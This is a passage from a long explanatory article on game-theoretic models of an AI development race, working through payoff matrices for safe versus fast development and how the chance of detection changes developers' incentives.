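# A two-player game of safety versus speed in AI development: payoffs, detection risk and when cutting corners pays

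## The choice between careful and fast development, and how to read a game

The idealised AI race is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome also depends on what others decide. In the model, two teams develop competing AI products. Each team can check its data, test its product and fix the problems it finds, which costs money and delays the launch. Or it can skip some of those tests, which saves money and gets the product to market sooner. The careful approach is called SAFE and the faster one UNSAFE. These labels describe how a team works, not how its product turns out, so an UNSAFE product may never hurt anyone.

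*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) explains that precautions take effort and time, so SAFE development is both costlier and slower. How much the delay matters depends on the rival. Neither team falls behind if both test, but if only one does, some of its customers may have bought the other product by the time it launches. A team therefore cannot find its best choice from its own budget alone.

### Where the model comes from

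The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts set out their research plans in *Modelling and influencing the AI bidding war*, a paper for a January 2019 conference on AI, ethics and society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave them a grant for a project on "Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race". In July 2019, they and Francisco C. Santos presented the model in a preprint, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the revised paper in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*.

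The later title is closer to the question behind the work. Writing for a general audience in The Conversation, members of the team pointed out that there are hundreds of AI races, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. Developers in any of them may neglect safety to get ahead. But heavy-handed rules might hold back benefits, and the team gave better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling as examples. So the team wanted to know which races need regulation and which do better without it.

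"Better" here means a higher average payoff for the developers, which is how Han and colleagues measure social welfare. An injury to a customer from a faulty product counts only if it also causes the developer a loss. This matters a lot when the model implies that a race needs no regulation.

They chose a model because they saw no adequate data on such races. In the journal version they are also more careful about whether a race exists, calling it "alleged" and adding that belief in a race may be enough to produce one, since people who think they are racing will act accordingly. Seven years after the preprint, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, still describe the direct empirical evidence as limited. Their experiment, in which pairs of people play a version of the race, supplies some data on how people behave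 under the model's rules. An experiment of this kind cannot show whether those rules resemble the position of a real AI company.

### Reading a payoff matrix

Game theorists write a situation like this as a payoff matrix. The one below uses made-up numbers, which can be read as profits in millions. One developer picks a row and the rival picks a column, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

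| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays SAFE** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both are careful, each earns 4. If the developer is careful and the rival is not, the developer earns nothing and the rival earns 6. The game is symmetric, meaning the two players could swap places without changing anything, so we need to follow only the developer's payoffs.

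Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason, so payoffs need not be money. A developer that strongly dislikes releasing untested products would have lower payoffs in its UNSAFE row.

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If the rival plays SAFE, the developer gets 4 from SAFE and 6 from UNSAFE, so UNSAFE is the best reply. If the rival plays UNSAFE, the developer gets 0 from SAFE and 2 from UNSAFE, so UNSAFE is again the best reply. A choice that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does is a dominant choice, and in this matrix UNSAFE is dominant for both developers.

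A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. We can find one by checking each cell for a developer that would gain by switching. If both play SAFE, either developer can raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by switching to UNSAFE. If only one plays SAFE, that developer can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by switching. If both play UNSAFE, a developer that switched would drop from 2 to 0, so neither switches. Both playing UNSAFE is therefore the only equilibrium, even though each developer would get 4 instead of 2 if both played SAFE.

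An equilibrium is thus not a recommendation to the two players as a pair, and it doesn't necessarily predict what they will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether the theory predicts what people do. Doubts about equilibria date back to the origin of this payoff matrix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in 1950. Flood and Dresher apparently saw the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

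Some games have no equilibrium in which both players make the same choice. Changing one number in the matrix produces such a game. If two untested products fail in public at the same time, both developers could lose 2 instead of earning 2. UNSAFE still has the higher payoff against a careful rival (6 instead of 4), but SAFE is now better against a careless one (0 instead of a loss of 2). The game then has two equilibria, each with one careful and one careless developer, and the matrix doesn't determine which developer is the careful one.

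There is also an equilibrium in which both developers choose at random, a mixed equilibrium. To find it, one needs the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Let the rival play SAFE with probability q. Then:

- SAFE brings 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so on average 4q.
- UNSAFE brings 6 with probability q and −2 otherwise, so on average 6q − 2(1 − q) = 8q − 2.

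The developer will choose at random only if both averages are equal. This gives 4q = 8q − 2, so q = 1/2. If both developers play SAFE half of the time, neither can do better by changing its own odds. Both then play UNSAFE a quarter of the time, which is the outcome they both like least. The mixed equilibrium makes more sense as a description of a large group of developers, half of whom work carefully, because few companies would decide about product testing at random. Nash showed in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, if mixed equilibria are included.

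### Four games with different consequences for safety

The undated textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* sorts two-player situations by how the players rank the four possible outcomes. For SAFE and UNSAFE, the relevant comparisons are which choice has the higher payoff against a careful rival, which has the higher payoff against a careless one, and whether the developers' payoffs are higher when both are careful or both are careless. Each of the other games in this table differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the matrix above, in a single number.

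| Game | Both SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | both UNSAFE |
| Deadlock | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | both UNSAFE |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 | one SAFE, one UNSAFE |
| Coordination game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | both SAFE; both UNSAFE |

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, UNSAFE is dominant, although both developers would be better off if both played SAFE. A rule that binds both of them to SAFE raises each payoff from 2 to 4, so the developers themselves have reason to welcome it. Turocy and von Stengel note that people sometimes use the game to argue for treaties and laws for this reason. Reassurance does not help, because a developer that felt certain its rival would play SAFE would still skip the tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player in this game needs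 to know only its own payoffs to see that the dominant choice is better.

In **Deadlock**, UNSAFE is also dominant and both developers play it, but they are better off that way, with 5 each instead of 4. A safety rule would lower each developer's payoff by 1, so both can be expected to fight it. There may still be an excellent case for the rule, but it has to be based on harm to people whose losses are not in the matrix. An observer who sees two companies cutting corners cannot tell from their behaviour which of these two games they are playing. The games differ in what the companies would earn if both were careful, which neither company can find out on its own.

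In a **chicken game**, each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. The name comes from the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. One developer is therefore likely to be careful while the other takes most of the market, but both may be careless if each expects the other to give way. A developer also has a motive to announce early and loudly that it will not slow down, because if its rival believes the announcement, the rival's best reply is to play SAFE.

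A **coordination game** is one in which each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Careful development can then sustain itself without any penalty for cutting corners, but so can careless development. With the numbers in the table, if a developer thinks its rival will play SAFE with probability q, SAFE earns 4q on average and UNSAFE earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. SAFE is therefore the better choice only if q is above two thirds. Game theorists call UNSAFE risk-dominant here because it earns more against a rival equally likely to do either, 2.5 compared with 2. Two developers who know little about each other may well settle on UNSAFE, although both would earn twice as much if both were careful. Open inspections or published test results could build enough trust for them to choose SAFE.

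In the remaining case, SAFE is the dominant choice, so developers need no added incentive to play it. The game may even be a reversed prisoner's dilemma, in which both play SAFE although each would earn more if both played UNSAFE.

A regulator who wants a different equilibrium has to change the payoffs, and sometimes changing one is enough. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider that can offer good or bad service to a customer who cannot check the quality before signing. Bad service is cheaper and therefore dominant for the provider. The customer foresees this and does not sign. If a clause lets the customer cancel, bad service no longer brings the provider any extra profit, and a second equilibrium appears in which the provider offers good service and the customer buys it. Bad service with no sale is still an equilibrium, so the clause does not guarantee the better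 outcome.

### The quantities in the AI race

Han and colleagues calculate the four payoffs in the AI race from a few quantities, called parameters, each of which represents some part of a developer's situation.

| Symbol | Name | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b | round benefit | the market revenue that the two developers divide in each round |
| c | cost of safety | what a developer pays in each round in which it plays SAFE |
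| s | speed advantage | how fast UNSAFE development is when SAFE development has speed 1; always above 1 |
| p | detection probability | the chance that an UNSAFE developer is found out in a round; the original papers write p_fo |
| p_r | setback probability | the chance that always playing UNSAFE ends in an accident that wipes out the developer's own gains |
| B | prize | the final reward for finishing the race first |
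| W | race length | the average number of rounds a SAFE developer needs to finish |

A round is one step of development, at the end of which a developer has something it can sell. The prize is separate from this income and stands for what the researchers call AI supremacy, a lead over everyone else in some domain. A SAFE developer reaches it in W rounds and an UNSAFE one in W/s, where W is the length of the race and s is the speed advantage. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the UNSAFE developer needs only about 67 rounds. A developer that never takes precautions faces the full setback probability, and one that skips them half of the time faces half of it.

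In the full model, a population of developers plays over many rounds, and developers tend to imitate whoever earns more. Each round is played between two developers. The running example uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which means that the market is worth 4 in each round, safety costs 1, and an UNSAFE developer completes three steps in the time a SAFE one needs for two. Han and colleagues use the same values in their figures. The values are illustrative, not estimated from company accounts. The units do not matter, since multiplying b and c by the same number leaves every best reply in a round unchanged. If nobody checks for unsafe development, nothing goes wrong and there is no final prize, these three numbers determine all four payoffs.

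## The payoffs when nobody checks: the cost of safety and the speed advantage

The payoffs follow from these three numbers and two rules. The developers divide the round benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and only a developer that plays SAFE pays the cost of safety c. The detection probability p is zero for now, so nobody finds out which products were not tested. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the matrix in this form.

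A developer's share of the revenue is its own speed divided by the sum of both speeds. Two developers that work the same way get half each. If only one cuts corners, the speeds are 1 and s, so the careful developer gets 1/(s + 1) of the revenue and the careless one gets s/(s + 1). With s = 1.5, that is 40% and 60%. Subtracting c from the payoff of a careful developer gives the four entries:

- SAFE against SAFE: b/2 − c = 2 − 1 = 1
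- SAFE against UNSAFE: b/(s + 1) − c = 1.6 − 1 = 0.6
- UNSAFE against SAFE: sb/(s + 1) = 2.4
- UNSAFE against UNSAFE: b/2 = 2

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays SAFE** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

### What a developer gains by cutting corners

If the rival is careful, a developer that switches from SAFE to UNSAFE goes from 1 to 2.4. If the rival is careless, it goes from 0.6 to 2. The gain is 1.4 in both cases, and the formulas show that this is no accident of the numbers:

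- Against SAFE: sb/(s + 1) − (b/2 − c) = c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1))
- Against UNSAFE: b/2 − (b/(s + 1) − c) = c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1))

The first term, c, is the cost saved by skipping the tests, which is 1.0 here. The second is the revenue taken from the rival. Skipping the tests raises a developer's market share from 50% to 60% against a careful rival and from 40% to 50% against a careless one. Either way, the developer gains a tenth of a market worth 4, which is 0.4.

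Both terms are positive whenever safety has a cost (c > 0) and UNSAFE development is faster (s > 1), so UNSAFE is the dominant choice.

The next table keeps b at 4 and varies the other two numbers.

| Speed advantage s | Revenue taken from the rival | Total gain if c = 0.1 | Total gain if c = 0.5 | Total gain if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
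| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

Each increase in speed adds less to a developer's payoff than the one before, because the developer can take at most the half of the market that its rival would otherwise have had. With c = 1, the saved cost of safety is the larger part of the gain from cutting corners until s reaches 3, so most of the temptation in the running example comes from that cost rather than from the delay. If c is only 0.1, the delay matters more than the cost, even at s = 1.5.

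Even if a government subsidy covered the whole cost of safety, a developer would still gain 0.4 by cutting corners, because it would reach customers sooner.

At s = 3, a careful developer with a careless rival gets a quarter of the market, which just covers its safety costs. If s is higher, the careful developer loses money in every round. A real company might then leave the market, but the model doesn't include that option.

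Splitting the revenue in proportion to speed is an assumption. *To Regulate or Not* at first describes the fastest team as taking the whole benefit of a round, although its formulas use proportional shares. If the faster team took everything, UNSAFE would earn 4 against SAFE, and SAFE would lose 1. The gain from cutting corners would rise from 1.4 to 3.

### Why the bare matrix is a deadlock

Each developer earns b/2 − c when both are careful and b/2 when both are careless. The speed advantage doesn't affect either payoff because neither developer is faster, so the payoffs differ only by the cost of safety. In the running example, each developer earns 1 if both test and 2 if neither does.

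A player gets 2.4 for cutting corners alone, 2 if both cut corners, 1 if both are careful and 0.6 for being careful alone. The game is therefore a deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would do better if both were careful than if both cut corners. No values of b, c and s can produce that order as long as safety has a cost and UNSAFE is faster. Fernández Domingos and Han, who use the same four payoffs in their experiment, also classify the one-round game as a deadlock.

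Together, the two developers earn 2 if both are careful, 3 if only one is and 4 if neither is. The total rises by 1 each time a developer stops testing, because that developer saves 1. It also takes 0.4 from its rival, but this doesn't change the total, and if both cut corners, the two transfers cancel out.

This result is weak evidence about whether careless AI development is a good idea. The matrix includes the cost of testing but not the harm that testing prevents, so safety can only look like a waste of money. The developers themselves can have a reason to prefer that both be careful only if the payoffs include accidents.

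### A market of fixed size

The market is worth 4 in every round, whatever the developers do, which is a strong assumption. Two careless developers each work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, yet they have no more revenue to divide. If earlier releases attracted more customers, mutual UNSAFE would pay even more.

But a market can also shrink if people stop trusting its products. Suppose it is worth M if both developers are careful and 4 if either is not. If both are careful, each earns M/2 − 1. This is more than the 2 from mutual UNSAFE if M is above 6, and more than the 2.4 from cutting corners alone if M is above 6.8. So between 6 and 6.8 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 6.8 it is a coordination game, because SAFE is the best reply to SAFE, but against UNSAFE it earns 0.6, less than the 2 from also choosing UNSAFE.

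Trust would therefore have to make the market more than 50% larger before the developers had a common interest in safety, and more than 70% larger before either had a reason to stay careful when its rival was careful. *To Regulate or Not* lists public trust among the factors its model omits, but as something that might change the length of the race rather than the size of the market.

Each company's share of a fixed market also shrinks as more companies join the race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race in groups of up to five. If k of N companies are careful, their speeds and those of the careless companies add up to k + s(N − k). A careful company earns b divided by this sum, minus c, and a careless one earns s times b divided by it.

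Pham and colleagues keep b at 4 for all group sizes. Five careful companies then each earn revenue of 0.8 and spend 1 on safety, so each loses 0.2 per round. *To Regulate or Not* uses b = 6 in a simulation with five teams, which turns that loss into a profit of 0.2. With b = 4, UNSAFE is still dominant in a group of five, although the gain from switching to it is a little smaller than with two companies. The gain is about 1.29 if the other four are careful and 1.23 if they are careless.

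### Customers who would pay for safety

In the basic payoff matrix, a tested product sells for no more than an untested one. Suppose customers pay a premium for careful work, which earns a SAFE developer an extra m in each round without reducing the rival's revenue. Both SAFE payoffs then rise by m, to 1 + m and 0.6 + m, and the UNSAFE payoffs don't change.

| Premium m | SAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Game |
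|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | deadlock |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2 | SAFE is dominant |

SAFE is the dominant choice when the premium is above 1.4, the full gain from cutting corners. A premium above 1 makes mutual SAFE better than mutual UNSAFE, because it covers the cost of safety. Between 1 and 1.4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a faster developer can take revenue from a slower one. Without this speed advantage, the game would change directly from deadlock to one in which SAFE is dominant.

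A premium of 1.4 is large relative to a careful developer's revenue, which is 2 against a careful rival and 1.6 against a careless one. Its customers would have to pay 70% more in the first case and 87.5% more in the second.

Customers who care about safety might also change supplier instead of paying more. The market then stays at 4, and SAFE is the better choice only if a careful developer with a careless rival holds more than three quarters of it. At exactly three quarters, the careful developer has 3 in revenue and pays 1 for testing, so it earns 2, the same as it would by cutting corners. The careless developer earns 1, the same as it would by testing too. In the running example the careful developer has only 40% of the market, so customers would need a very strong preference for tested products. If they had one, competition for them would lead both developers to test and earn 1 each.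 Both would earn 2 if neither tested, because testing doesn't give either a larger share when both do it.

Customers can favour safer products only if they can tell which ones are safer. In the version of the full model used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), safety concerns stop everyone from adopting an UNSAFE developer's product in any round in which the developer is found to have cut corners. When p = 0, this never happens, so customers in the bare matrix may care a great deal about safety and still buy the untested product because they don't know that it is untested.

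### Unequal teams and other ways to be fast

In the matrix, both developers have the same speed, costs and access to customers. Real teams differ, and a stronger one might be able to pay for testing and still stay ahead. To see how such a lead affects the payoffs, we can change the running example so that one team is three times as fast as the other when they work in the same way, while UNSAFE still multiplies each team's speed by 1.5.

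| Stronger team | Weaker team | Stronger team's payoff | Weaker team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 2 | 0 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 3.27 | −0.27 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 3 | 1 |

The stronger team can play SAFE and stay ahead. If it does so while the weaker team plays UNSAFE, their speeds are 3 and 1.5, and the stronger team keeps two thirds of the market. But it would earn 3 instead of 1.67 if it also played UNSAFE, so UNSAFE is still dominant for both teams. Because of its lead, extra speed would add only about 0.3 to its revenue instead of 0.4, but the cost of safety is unchanged. The lead would matter more if there were a prize for finishing first, because the stronger team could win it while playing SAFE.

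The weaker team is much worse off, because its safety costs use up all of its revenue if both teams are careful. A safety requirement that costs every company the same amount can therefore ruin a small competitor even when a market leader can afford it. The difference would be smaller if the cost grew with a company's size.

Other models include inequality from the start. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both, and examines how their relative technical knowledge affects their willingness to cut corners. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary how many competitors each developer has, while keeping speeds and costs equal. In their simulations, unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had very many competitors and most had only a few. Giving every developer the same four neighbours on a grid made almost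 no difference. But those simulations include accidents and a large final prize. In the payoff matrix alone, who competes with whom doesn't matter, because UNSAFE is the best reply to every rival.

The last assumption is that developers can only gain speed by cutting corners. Real companies can also hire more engineers, buy more computing power or have better ideas. If both do so to the same extent, their market shares don't change. A careful developer would pay up to 0.4 per round to match a careless rival's speed, since that is the revenue it would win back. It would still have to pay for safety, and the rival could buy extra speed too.

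Testing may even make development faster, because faults are often cheaper to fix when a team finds them early. In that case, s would be below 1, and a developer that skipped the tests would lose customers. With c = 1, it would still earn more by skipping them unless its speed fell below a third of its rival's, because the cost it saves is so large compared with the market. With c = 0.1, SAFE would become the better choice once skipping tests slowed development by about 10%.

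## How the chance of being caught changes the best choice

*To Regulate or Not* adds a simple form of regulation to the game. In each round, an UNSAFE developer has a chance p of being caught skipping its tests, whether by an inspector, a journalist or a customer. The model does not distinguish between them. A caught developer earns nothing in that round, because nobody uses its product. If its rival is not caught, the rival takes the whole market.

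SAFE developers cut no corners, so they cannot be caught. If both developers are UNSAFE, each runs the risk separately, so in a given round one may be caught and lose its revenue while the other escapes.

### The payoffs with detection

- **SAFE against SAFE:** b/2 − c, as before. This is 1 in the running example.
- **SAFE against UNSAFE:** with probability p the rival is out of the market and the careful developer gets all of b. Otherwise it gets the slower developer's share, b/(s + 1). It pays c either way, so its payoff is −c + (1 − p)b/(s + 1) + pb, or 0.6 + 2.4p.
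- **UNSAFE against SAFE:** the careless developer gets the larger share if it escapes and nothing if it does not. Its payoff is (1 − p)sb/(s + 1), or 2.4(1 − p).
- **UNSAFE against UNSAFE:** a developer that escapes gets b/2 if its rival also escapes and b if its rival does not. Its payoff is (1 − p)[(1 − p)b/2 + pb], which simplifies to (1 − p²)b/2, or 2(1 − p²).

The last formula means that two careless developers together hold the full market unless both lose it in the same round, which happens with probability p².

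| p | SAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 | both UNSAFE |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.92 | both UNSAFE |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.68 | both UNSAFE |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 | one SAFE, one UNSAFE |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.28 | both SAFE |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 | both SAFE |
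| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | both SAFE |

Rare inspections reduce what the developers earn without changing what they do. At p = 0.4, each earns 1.68 instead of 2, and both still skip the tests. At higher values of p, their behaviour changes in two steps.

### Two thresholds

Take a developer whose rival is careful. It earns 1 from SAFE and 2.4(1 − p) from UNSAFE, so cutting corners gains it 1.4 − 2.4p. The gain disappears at p = 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. The 1.4 is what the developer gains by cutting corners unnoticed, and the 2.4 is what it loses in a round in which someone notices. In symbols, we set (1 − p)sb/(s + 1) equal to b/2 − c and solve for p:

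p2 = 1 − (b − 2c)(s + 1)/(2sb)

Above p2, SAFE is the best reply to SAFE.

If the rival is careless, the developer earns 0.6 + 2.4p from SAFE and 2(1 − p²) from UNSAFE. These are equal when p² + 1.2p − 0.7 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.43. The general equation is p² + 2kp − (s − 1)/(s + 1) − 2c/b = 0, where k stands for s/(s + 1), the faster developer's share of the market. Its positive solution is

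p1 = −k + √(k² + (s − 1)/(s + 1) + 2c/b)

Above p1, SAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE. The two formulas divide the running example into three ranges. When the chance of being caught is below 0.43, both developers cut corners. Above 0.58, neither does, because SAFE is dominant. Between the two values, each developer's best reply is the opposite of its rival's choice, so the game is chicken.

The 58% chance of being caught applies to a whole round, so it requires less strict supervision than it may seem to. If a round lasts a year, a 7% chance of discovery each month is enough to produce it.

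The threshold differs in other games. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development and may each break the agreement in secret. A country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if its secret advance succeeds and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time to respond. Successful cheating therefore adds 0.7 to a country's payoff, and detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2. A detection probability of about 32% removes the incentive to cheat, even though most secret advances would still succeed. The threshold is lower than 58% because Gan's countries get much more from restraint, relative to what they could get by cheating, than the two developers get from testing. The payoffs in both games are chosen rather than estimated, so neither percentage is a target for real inspectors.

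Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, because a country that holds back alone earns less than it would by racing. In the AI race, frequent detection means that both developers skipping tests is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer that tests its product gains the customers of a rival caught not testing.

### Why the middle range is a chicken game

When p = 0, a developer gains 1.4 by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Detection makes the rival's choice matter. Subtracting one gain from the other gives

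(1.4 − 2.4p) − (1.4 − 2.4p − 2p²) = 2p²

In general, the difference is p²b/2, so cutting corners is always more attractive against a careful rival than against a careless one. A careful developer profits every time its careless rival is caught. If it cuts corners too, it loses part of that profit, because in some of those rounds it also loses its own customers. Against a careful rival, it has no such profit to lose.

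At p = 0.5, the full matrix is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays SAFE** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.2 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A developer does better by choosing UNSAFE against a careful rival (a payoff of 1.2, versus 1 for SAFE) and SAFE against a careless one (1.8, versus 1.5 for UNSAFE). The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither developer randomises, each with one careful and one careless developer.

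When one developer tests and the other does not, the careful developer does better, with a payoff of 1.8 against 1.2. This differs from the game of chicken, where the driver who refuses to swerve wins, because the careless developer might seem to be the one in that driver's position. Each developer would like to be the only one that tests, and both like it least when both test. A developer therefore has a motive to announce that it *will* follow the precautions, because a rival that believes the announcement does better by skipping them. This holds throughout the middle range of the running example.

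There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let the rival play SAFE with probability q. Then:

- SAFE brings q + 1.8(1 − q) = 1.8 − 0.8q on average.
- UNSAFE brings 1.2q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − 0.3q on average.

The two expected payoffs are equal at q = 0.6, so each developer plays SAFE 60% of the time and earns 1.32 on average. Both play SAFE in 36% of cases, neither does in 16%, and only one does in the other 48%. If the game described a large market, three in five developers would work carefully.

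The share of UNSAFE play in the mixed equilibrium is very sensitive to p. It equals (1.4 − 2.4p)/(2p²), which is 79% at p = 0.45, 40% at p = 0.5 and 13% at p = 0.55. An inspectorate that raised the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would see no effect, but a small further increase could greatly reduce UNSAFE play. Anyone who evaluated the programme before then might well conclude that inspections don't work.

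*To Regulate or Not* instead draws a single boundary, the chance of being caught above which developers that are always careful earn more than developers that never are, against an opponent equally likely to be either. If there are no accidents and the race is too long for the final prize to matter, the boundary is at about 0.49 in the running example, inside the chicken range.

### What moves the thresholds

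The market is worth 4 in every row of the next table. The last column gives the detection probability above which each developer earns more when both are careful than when both are careless.

| Speed advantage s | Cost of safety c | SAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE above (p1) | SAFE is the best reply to SAFE above (p2) | Mutual SAFE pays more than mutual UNSAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
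| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Halving the cost of safety from 1 to 0.5 lowers p2 from 0.58 to 0.375, while doubling the speed advantage from 1.5 to 3 raises it only to 0.67. Even an unlimited speed advantage would raise it no further than 0.75. Cheaper testing can therefore remove much of the need for stricter inspection, but not all of it, because the speed advantage would keep p2 at about 0.17 even if a subsidy covered the whole cost of safety.

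Expensive safety is a bigger obstacle. If c is greater than b/2, even certain detection fails to make SAFE the best reply to SAFE, because two careful developers both lose money, while a developer that is certain to be caught earns zero. With c = 2.5, for example, mutual SAFE brings each developer −0.5.

The risk of detection can still make SAFE the best reply to UNSAFE. At p = 1, when cutting corners is always detected, and c = 2.5, a careful developer with a careless rival has the market to itself and earns 1.5, while the rival earns nothing. The market can support one careful developer but is too small for two.

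Suppose inspectors also wrongly accuse a careful developer in 10% of rounds, and a false accusation lowers its payoff as much as a justified one. The thresholds then rise from 0.43 and 0.58 to about 0.50 and 0.62. False alarms lower the payoff from SAFE, so inspectors have to catch real offenders more often to compensate.

### What the two developers would prefer

An equilibrium in which both are careful need not be one that the developers like. Each earns b/2 − c if both test and (1 − p²)b/2 if neither does. Mutual SAFE therefore pays more only if p²b/2 is greater than c, or

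p > √(2c/b)

In the running example, this is about 0.71. *To Regulate or Not* derives the same condition for very long races when the risk of accidents is zero. The speed advantage does not affect this comparison, just as in the bare matrix.

When the chance of being caught (p) is between 0.58 and 0.71, the risk of detection keeps both developers at SAFE, even though both would prefer that neither tested. At p = 0.65, each would earn about 1.16 if neither tested, compared with 1 if both did. But a secret pact to skip the tests would not last, because a developer that broke it by testing would take the whole market whenever its rival was caught, and so earn 2.16. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, since competition pushes both developers towards safety.

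For cases like this, where accidents are rare and detection is moderately likely, *To Regulate or Not* recommends promoting UNSAFE development and notes that less monitoring would raise social welfare. But its measure of welfare leaves out harm to outsiders, which is usually what government inspections are meant to prevent. Including that harm could reverse the recommendation.

When the chance of being caught is above 0.71, the developers prefer mutual SAFE to mutual UNSAFE, but they would still earn more without inspections. Each would earn 2 by skipping the tests if there were no inspections, compared with 1 for doing the tests under frequent inspections. The threshold compares SAFE and UNSAFE under the same inspection regime, while a company lobbying against that regime is comparing what it earns with and without inspections.

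A single owner of both companies would make yet another choice. The combined payoff is 2 if both companies test, 3 if only one does and 4(1 − p²) if neither does. The owner would therefore test at neither company when p is below 0.5 and at only one when p is above 0.5. One company that tests is enough to keep revenue coming in when the other is caught, so testing at both would add expense without adding revenue. The payoffs leave out accidents, so the only benefit of testing is protection against losing customers.

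### When detection creates a prisoner's dilemma

Without detection, the payoff matrix could never be a prisoner's dilemma. With detection, developers who both choose SAFE keep the revenue they would lose if both chose UNSAFE and were caught. If safety is cheap and UNSAFE development is much faster, both can prefer mutual SAFE to mutual UNSAFE while each is still tempted to cut corners.

Take b = 4, s = 3, c = 0.05 and p = 0.2:

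| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays SAFE** | 1.95, 1.95 | 1.55, 2.40 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | 2.40, 1.55 | 1.92, 1.92 |

UNSAFE is dominant because it yields 2.40 rather than 1.95 against a developer that plays SAFE, and 1.92 rather than 1.55 against one that plays UNSAFE. Yet both developers would have slightly higher payoffs if both played SAFE. Testing would lower each developer's payoff by 0.05, but each would avoid an average loss of 0.08 from the rounds in which both are caught. This net gain of 0.03 per round is much smaller than the 0.45 that a developer gains by cutting corners alone.

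With these values of b, s and c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between about 0.16 and 0.29, and a chicken game from there to 0.35. Up to about 0.34, it is the familiar kind of chicken game, in which a careless developer earns more than a careful opponent. At p = 0.3, the careless developer earns 2.10 and the careful one earns 1.85.

A range with a prisoner's dilemma exists only if the cost of safety, c, is very low. Specifically, √(2c/b) must be below p1, which means 2c/b < ((s − 1)/(2s))². With a market of 4, c has to be below about 0.22 if s = 3 and below about 0.06 if s = 1.5. The running example has c = 1, far above these limits. It is a deadlock unless detection turns it into chicken or makes SAFE dominant.

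### Where the customers go

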